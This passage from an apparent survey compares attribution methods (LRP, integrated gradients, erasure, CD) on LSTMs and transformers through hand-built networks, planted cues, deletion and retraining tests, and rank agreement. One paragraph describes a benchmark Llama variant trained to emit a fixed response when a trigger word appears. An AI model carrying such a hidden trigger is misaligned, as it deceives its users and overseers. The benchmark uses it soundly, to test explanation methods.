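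Gradient times input gave the "a" in "acb" a nonzero score partly by luck. With one "a", the gate is at 0.98 and still has some slope. With two, the gate is so close to 1 that its slope disappears, so both a's in "aacb" receive a score of zero.

All five methods failed on the automaton. This network clears its memory at every step and writes only the current letter, while its previous state acts only through the input gate. LRP therefore marks only the last letter, and so do the gradient methods except integrated gradients, whose maps followed no clear pattern. Occlusion fails because replacing a letter with a zero vector leaves the memory empty, which returns the network to its starting state and erases everything before that letter as well.

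On the bracket task, only LRP gave reasonable results. It marked the matching bracket whenever there was one. The gradient methods gave zero everywhere because the unit that holds the top of the stack is heavily saturated.

For a quantitative comparison, Hao took 100 random strings containing at least one required pair, then removed the highest-scoring letter and recomputed the attributions until no pair remained. Unlike deleting words from a sentence, deleting a letter always leaves a valid string. The table gives the average share of each string removed, in per cent:

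| Method | Seven counters | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients performs almost as well as possible on the counters but barely better than chance on the automaton, even though both networks give the same answer for every string. Someone explaining a trained LSTM doesn't know which kind of computation it has learned, and Hao concludes that heat maps warrant scepticism.

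### Two numerical failures

Hao also varied the weights to find out why methods failed. In the network with seven counters, the candidate for a letter is $\tanh(u)$, where $u$ is a weight. At $u$ = 8, 16 and 64, $\tanh(u)$ is almost exactly 1, and all three versions of the network give the string "accb" a score of 0.762. Gradient times input assigns zero to every letter at $u = 8$, while integrated gradients gives visibly different attributions for the three versions.

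This doesn't strictly violate implementation invariance, because the networks differ slightly. They differ much more when the letter vectors are scaled down, as they are along the path of integrated gradients. At a tenth of the full input, the candidate is $\tanh(0.8) = 0.664$ for $u = 8$ but almost 1 for $u = 64$. Implementation invariance covers only networks that agree on every possible input vector, so agreeing on every string isn't enough.

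LRP's failure arises when contributions cancel. Take the string "aba" in the single-counter network, where the memory is 0.462, then 0, then 0.462 again. At the last step, the old memory supplied none of the total and receives no relevance, so the first two letters get zero. Hao tested 1,000 strings that contained at least one such balanced prefix, using gates that were slightly open or closed so that the memory did not return exactly to zero:

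| Average memory after a balanced prefix | Network accuracy | Blank LRP attributions for the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| −0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| −0.00018 | 100% | 42.1% |
| −0.000025 | 100% | 92.3% |
| −0.0000033 | 100% | 99.8% |

Hao attributes the blank results to rounding. The stabilizer makes the problem worse. Without it, the tiny leftover memory cancels out of the calculation, and the letters of "aba" receive 0.432, −0.432 and 0.432, as Hao expected. With a leftover of 0.0001 and a stabilizer of 0.001, the first two letters receive only about 9% of those amounts. The fault is in the calculation, not in the idea of passing back shares. Computing gradient times input with the gates and activation ratios held constant should avoid it, because that doesn't involve dividing by the memory.

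### Do hand-built networks resemble trained ones?

Hao's networks have gates that are almost completely open or closed, which makes attribution difficult for gradient methods. Trained LSTMs can also saturate, as those trained to subtract numbers probably did. Earlier work also found that LSTMs naturally learn to count with their memory. But it is less clear that a trained LSTM would base a whole decision on a few saturated units.

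*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-built and trained versions of networks without recurrence. On a task in which some inputs cancel others, integrated gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients disappear. If trained LSTMs do the same, Hao's results exaggerate the failures of gradient methods.

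On most of the other tasks, errors were larger for the trained networks. The methods weren't necessarily worse there, because the expected attributions were those for a perfect network and the trained networks were slightly inaccurate. A hand-built network avoids that problem but may not be typical.

### Planting a cue in real text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained a network on data containing a known cue. They added two new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labeled each copy according to which token it contained. The copies added 20% to the training data. In a harder version, the token determined the label only if a third token was also present. In another, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. They also inserted single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, to keep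 the network from relying on just one token of a pair.

They then checked that the network used the cue. Their bidirectional LSTMs correctly classified at least 99.8% of new texts with planted tokens, while LSTMs trained without the tokens scored 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average. The agreement test lacks this kind of check, so an accurate prediction there doesn't show that the network used the subject.

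The next table gives the LSTMs' precision, which is the percentage of the top one or two words that are planted tokens. SST-2 contains short film reviews and IMDB contains long ones.

| Method | SST-2: single token | Token in context | Ordered pair | IMDB: single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 100 | 35 | 81 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 100 | 72 | 83 | 99 | 67 | 80 |
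| LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 66 | 80 |
| Length of the gradient | 95 | 50 | 51 | 100 | 50 | 52 |

All four methods find a single token in these reviews, but none finds pairs reliably. The gradient's length, which ranks words in the same order as the squared gradient, scores about 50% on pairs. Bastings and colleagues also measured how far down the ranking both tokens have been found, and concluded that a method can rank one token at the top and the other much lower.

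The ranking of methods also depends on the architecture. For BERT, the gradient's length had a precision of 87% to 100% across nine combinations of dataset and cue, while gradient times input reached 29% to 59%. A method that works well on a transformer may therefore work poorly on an LSTM, and vice versa.

The results come from one training run per model, and planted tokens are simpler than most of what a network learns from text. Bastings and colleagues also did not test LRP, CD or plain erasure. Still, the token-in-context test is directly relevant to the dispute over gates, because the third token supports neither class by itself and matters only by making another token count. An LSTM could implement this with a gate, in which case signal-take-all might miss the third token.

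### Benchmarks since 2025

Recent benchmarks with known answers mostly leave out recurrent networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* again uses subject–verb agreement in real sentences, but with BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. It attributes the difference between the scores of the two verb forms to the input words, and one of its measures is the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject.

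Lee and colleagues' benchmark includes a version of Llama trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears. For the more reliable version of this model, erasure placed all of its attribution on the trigger, while Shapley values placed 67% there and integrated gradients 4%. The model's rule favours erasure, since removing the trigger stops the response. For the less reliable version, even erasure placed only 8% on the trigger. The benchmark also exposed a bug in a widely used implementation of DeepLIFT, which applied a normalisation step to the wrong output. Fixing the bug reduced the error on one task to zero.

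In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted patterns such as pulses and waves in time series of random noise and trained two kinds of convolutional network to classify the series. Even in data this simple, attributions that located the pattern well often did badly when judged by how much removing the points they marked as important changed the prediction, and vice versa. The two measures correlated only weakly, so they apparently capture different things.

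Baer (2026) has since released *xaitimesynth*, software that generates such series, records where each feature lies and scores attributions against those locations. One could presumably use it with an LSTM. For text, it would be more direct to run LRP, CD and erasure on LSTMs trained with the planted tokens of Bastings and colleagues. Recording the gates at the same time would show whether the third token works through them, and so whether a zero from signal-take-all means that the method missed a cue or that the signal came from elsewhere.

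## Deletion tests and how far the methods agree with one another

Planted tokens and hand-set weights let researchers know the correct attributions, but only for artificial cues or networks. To compare methods on ordinary text, researchers mostly use deletion tests, which remove words in the order of their attributions and track the model's accuracy or class score. If the ranking is good, removing its top words should lower the accuracy or score sooner than removing random words.

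There are many versions of the deletion test. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) lists tests that remove the words ranked most important, tests that keep only those words, and tests that count the deletions needed to change the label. It criticizes all of them for removing or keeping each word entirely, when faithfulness is a matter of degree.

### Why deletion tests favour erasure

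Deletion tests and erasure both remove words and measure how far the probability of the true class falls. Erasure does this for every word in turn, so when a test deletes only one word per sentence, no other method's ranking can cause a larger fall. Erasure's lead on such a test is therefore not evidence that removal is the right way to define a word's contribution. With two or three deletions, erasure is no longer guaranteed to lead, because it scores words one at a time and can miss redundant pairs.

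The test is more informative about LRP and CD, because they compute attributions without deleting anything. If they do well, their attributions predict the results of an experiment that wasn't used to compute them. But someone who thinks of a contribution as a share of the score could still ask why an attribution should predict the effects of deletions.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches directly for the feature ranking with the best deletion and insertion curves. An insertion curve tracks the model's output as features are added back to an empty input. Because the ranking is chosen for its results on these tests, it should do well on them, so it is more useful as an upper limit for other methods than as a competitor.

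### Removing up to three words from film reviews

In 2019, Arras and colleagues extended their earlier deletion test to more methods. They used the same five-class sentiment LSTM and the same 1,849 sentences, and removed one, two or three words from each. They again removed words in decreasing order of attribution for the true class if the sentence was correctly classified, and in increasing order if it was misclassified.

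They scaled the change in accuracy $\Delta$ so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion measured by probability scores 100:

$$
100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}
$$

They chose occlusion as the upper mark because it resembles the test. The scaled results don't show how many predictions changed. For example, if random removal lowered accuracy by 10 points and occlusion by 60, a score of 97 would mean a fall of 58.5 points.

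| Method | Highest first, correctly classified | Lowest first, misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, half | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, absolute-value | −1 | −1 |

The standard deviations reach 16 points in the first column, so LRP's 97 is not clearly ahead of CD's 92. In the second column they are below 5 points, which makes LRP's lead over CD more convincing.

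Every method falls far short of 100 on misclassified sentences, including occlusion when it uses the class score. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a score of 1.0 and the wrong class 1.5. Deleting one word lowers the wrong class's score to 0.5, which corrects the prediction. Deleting a second word instead raises the true class's score to 1.2, which is too little to correct it. If occlusion uses the true class's score, the two words get attributions of 0 and −0.2, so the test deletes the second word first. If it uses the true class's probability, they get −0.24 and −0.05, so the test starts with the word whose deletion corrects the prediction.

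LRP and CD also explain the class score, so LRP's 49 is about the same as the 50 for occlusion that explains that score. Propagating the difference between the scores of the true and predicted classes, as Hao did with "are" and "is", would make the comparison with occlusion that explains the probability fairer. Both columns also require knowing the true class, whereas Arras and colleagues recommend explaining the predicted class for understanding a single sentence.

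LRP, CD and occlusion are almost equally good at finding the words that support a correct prediction, but of the three, only LRP identified the right numbers in the subtraction task. One reason may be that a review's sentiment often depends on a few strong words that any reasonable method can find, whereas subtraction depends on order. A second reason is that the deletion test uses only the ranking of the words. In the constructed network for "not good", eight of the ten rows of results, including those for CD and signal-take-all, rank "good" above "not". A deletion test would remove "good" first in all eight cases and give the same result, even though the eight assign incompatible roles to "not".

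### Masking the whole text

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues tested LSTMs too and got nearly the opposite result. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), they masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of each text, starting with the words that had the highest attributions. They plotted performance against the share of words masked and computed the area under the curve, so a lower value is better. The three tasks were inference between two sentences, long film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. These are the averages over five LSTMs per task:

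| Method | Inference | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 38.3 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| Gradient times input, length of the products | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 49.5 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 51.1 | 44.1 | 54.0 |
| LIME | 51.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Erasure | 54.7 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Random order, one value for all architectures | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

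The length of the gradient ranks words the same way as the squared gradient, which did badly in the test by Arras and colleagues. Here, gradient length is among the best methods, and erasure is hardly better than a random order for inference. Averaging gradient times input over the entries of a word vector gives the same ranking as the usual sum, and also does much worse than the lengths, which ignore sign.

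The amount of text removed may explain part of the reversal. Three words are 15% of a 20-word sentence, whereas the area gives a text with 80% of its words masked as much weight as one with 20% masked. Erasure scores each word with all the others present, so its scores may be unreliable once most of the others are gone. Erasure also used a zero baseline while the test used a mask token, so it lost some of its built-in advantage. But gradients also come from the full text, so neither reason fully explains why gradients did so well. The study did not include LRP or CD, and running them under both procedures on the same LSTMs would show how much the procedure matters.

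Erasure did better on another of the study's measures, ranking first for the LSTM on all three tasks. This measure compares several networks with the same architecture. Two networks' attributions for a text should be similar if their internal activations are similar, and should differ if the activations differ. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that simple perturbations may suit LSTMs because these methods don't depend on the details of the recurrence.

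### Testing the tests

Masking most of a text produces inputs unlike the training data, and *AttributionLab* (2023) shows that this can make a deletion test unreliable. The study used image classifiers designed so that the correct attributions were known. It ranked attribution methods by how well they matched those attributions, then by insertion and deletion tests. The two rankings agreed much less when a classifier responded to how unusual the altered images were as well as to the loss of important pixels.

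A test can also destroy more information for one method than for another. If a test blurs each word in proportion to its attribution, a method that gives every word a fairly high score will damage the text more than one that gives high scores to two words and zero to the rest. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that this can unfairly penalise some methods, and adjusts the scores for the expected loss of information.

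### Retraining after each deletion

Training a new network on the shortened texts avoids testing it on inputs unlike its training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced such a test for images in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain). If the information ranked as important really is important, a network trained without it should do worse than one trained on randomly masked data.

Redundancy can hide a good ranking. Consider "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a network relies on "great", a faithful method marks "great", but a new network can learn to use "liked" and remain accurate. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the attributions after every round:

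1. Train a network and compute attributions for every text.
2. Mask the 10% of words with the highest attributions.
3. Train a new network on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Compute attributions for the new network, mask another 10%, and repeat until every word is masked.

If the second network relies on "liked", a faithful method will now mark that word, and the next round will mask it. On artificial data with four redundant informative features, this recursive test matched the best possible order of removal, while the original ROAR didn't.

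Let $p(x)$ be performance after masking a share $x$ of the words by attribution, and $b(x)$ performance after masking the same share at random. The summary score is

$$
\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(x) - p(x)\big)\,dx}{\int_0^1 \big(b(x) - b(1)\big)\,dx}
$$

It is 0 for a ranking no better than random, and 1 if the first deletions immediately reduce performance to its level with everything masked. Madsen and colleagues tested eight datasets with a bidirectional LSTM that has an attention layer and with RoBERTa. These are some of the results in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

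| Model and dataset | Attention weights | Length of the gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, short film reviews | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| LSTM, long film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| LSTM, inference (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| LSTM, diabetes in hospital records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| LSTM, questions needing three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
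| RoBERTa, inference (SNLI) | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |

Integrated gradients does best on film reviews but worse than random on inference with the LSTM. With RoBERTa it does best on the same inference task. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that one has to measure faithfulness for each task and model. They also question whether integrated gradients is worth about 50 times the computation of a single gradient. They did not test LRP, CD or erasure.

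The retraining test has its own flaw, which Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. The attributions explain the correct label, so the test tends to mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. A new network can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Leakage makes a method look less faithful than it is, and Madsen and colleagues argue that it can't make a method look more faithful.

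The more basic limitation is that every round tests a new network. The test measures how well a method finds useful information in the data when used with a certain architecture, but not whether an attribution correctly describes a particular trained network. For example, when Li and colleagues removed the word-vector entry that their networks relied on most and retrained, part-of-speech accuracy didn't fall. Erasure had correctly described the original network, but it would have failed a test based on a single round of retraining.

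*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids retraining at every step by fine-tuning one model on partly masked texts beforehand. The deletion test then applies to that particular model, and the masked inputs resemble its training data. But as with Counterfactual Training, the person explaining the model must be able to change how it is trained.

### How similar the rankings are

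A more direct comparison asks how often two methods put words in the same order. Kendall's $\tau$ takes every pair of words in a text and computes

$$
\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}
$$

Identical rankings have a $\tau$ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. A value of 0.43 means the methods order about 71% of the pairs the same way.

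Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used $\tau$ to argue that attention weights are poor explanations. In their bidirectional LSTMs, attention had average correlations of 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and 0.05 to 0.44 with erasure, depending on the dataset and class. Gradients and erasure agreed better with each other. The paper reports only that their correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and erasure, except on SNLI. For short film reviews, where attention and erasure have a $\tau$ of about 0.33, an average gap would put the $\tau$ between gradients and erasure somewhat above 0.5.

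Even that moderate agreement is between two different quantities. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients but let them change when they deleted a word. Their gradients therefore leave out a word's effect through attention, much as signal-take-all leaves out a word's effect through the gates.

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared newer methods on a bidirectional LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. These included MNLI, an inference task like SNLI, and Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates.

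| Dataset | LSTM: LIME and integrated gradients | LIME and DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | DistilBERT: LIME and integrated gradients | LIME and DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| MNLI | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
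| Quora | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Average agreement between the methods is 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. These averages include two approximations of Shapley values but exclude comparisons between each approximation and the method it builds on. On the LSTM, the methods agree much more on single texts than on pairs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found signs of a similar trend in tabular data and suggested that methods may disagree more as models become more complex.

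None of these studies correlates LRP, CD and erasure with one another on the same LSTM. The near-tie on film reviews suggests that the methods' top words overlap, but two methods can also do equally well in a deletion test by removing different words.

### Why disagreement need not mean error

Most words in a sentence matter little, but $\tau$ gives them the same weight as the important ones. Suppose two methods agree exactly on the top two words of a 20-word sentence and order the other 18 at random. Only 37 of the 190 word pairs include a top word, so the expected $\tau$ is 0.19. $\tau$ can also be high when two methods disagree about the most important word. If one method ranks a word first, another ranks it last, and they order the other 19 words identically, $\tau$ is 0.8.

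Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise, but point out that this noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and erasure. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why attention agreed less with gradients and erasure than those two agreed with each other.

Neely and colleagues add that a text may have several equally faithful rankings of its words. If two words together indicate a contradiction, there may be no right answer as to which is more important. Requiring methods to agree would then count one of two good explanations as wrong. It would also imply that at most one of their methods came close to explaining DistilBERT, a conclusion they reject.

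*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing inputs and a definition of what they measure. By this standard, a disagreement between erasure and LRP on "not" is expected, because erasure measures the effect of removing the word, while LRP measures the word's share of the score.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they describe the model well. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms, such as completeness, tend to produce similar attributions. Methods that share those axioms may therefore agree because of their design, even if they describe the model poorly.

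In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues again advise against judging attention-based explanations by rank correlation. They recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition for the task. That check would find plausible explanations, which may not be faithful to the model.

### Who ran the comparisons

Developers often test their own methods, and those methods often win:

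| Comparison | Tested methods its authors developed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Murdoch and colleagues, words and phrases | CD, cell decomposition | CD best, except on Yelp words, where cell decomposition led |
| Poerner and colleagues | LIMSSE | LIMSSE best on most document tests, LRP and DeepLIFT most consistent |
| Du and colleagues | REAT | REAT best |
| Arras and colleagues | LRP, signal-take-all | LRP and gradient times input passed subtraction; LRP, CD and erasure nearly level on supporting words |
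| Jin and colleagues | SOC, SCD | Both better than CD |
| *MambaLRP* | MambaLRP | MambaLRP best on all four text tasks |
| Hao, hand-built LSTMs | None | No overall winner |
| Atanasova and colleagues | None | Gradient lengths best at masking |
| Madsen and colleagues | None | Winner depends on task and model |

This pattern can arise without bad faith, because developers build a method around a property they think matters and then naturally test for that property. They also know how to run their own method well, whereas Murdoch and colleagues struggled to make integrated gradients work at all.

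The most convincing results are therefore good scores that a method gets in a competitor's tests. Poerner and colleagues had their own method to promote, yet LRP was among the most consistent in their tests. In tests by LRP's developers, CD scored 92 on film reviews. Earlier results can also affect which methods a later comparison includes. Arras and colleagues left out integrated gradients because it had done worse than CD in the tests by Murdoch and colleagues and worse than LRP in those by Poerner and colleagues. But Murdoch and colleagues had developed CD themselves, and Poerner and colleagues suspected that they had used too few steps for the LSTM.

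### Theoretical limits and their conditions

Some disagreement comes from the models themselves. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares decision trees with linear models that make equivalent predictions. If the function they are learning contains an interaction between features, the tree can represent it and the linear model can't, so their attributions differ even with unlimited data. The proof doesn't cover LSTMs, but it supports the objection to judging an LSTM's attributions by the weights of a logistic regression, even when the two models are almost equally accurate.

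*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no method can rank every feature without ties while being both faithful to each model and stable when the model is retrained. In a survey of 77 public datasets, retraining could reverse the top of the ranking in 68%. The same could happen with reviews in which "terrible" and "awful" usually occur together. One LSTM may learn to rely mainly on "terrible" and another on "awful", and a faithful method should then rank the two words differently for each network. Averaging over many networks gives a stable result, but the two words tie and the result no longer explains any single network.

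*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. It proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, a user with these attributions isn't guaranteed to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model would behave if the input changed. For example, the function $2x - x^2$ is 0 at a baseline of $x = 0$ and 0.75 at $x = 1.5$, so completeness requires an attribution of +0.75. But raising $x$ to 1.6 lowers the value to 0.64.

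This theorem is about what users can infer, although people sometimes summarise it as a conflict between desirable properties. It holds only without strong extra assumptions about the data or the training. It also doesn't directly cover erasure or CD's separate word scores, since neither has to add up to a difference from a baseline. Erasure measures the effect of removing a word, but it offers no guarantee about the effect of replacing that word with another.

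*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, which makes a similar remark by Jacovi and Goldberg precise. The theorem applies to explanations meant to reproduce the model's outputs, so it covers a list of word scores for one sentence only if someone uses the list to predict the model's output on other sentences.
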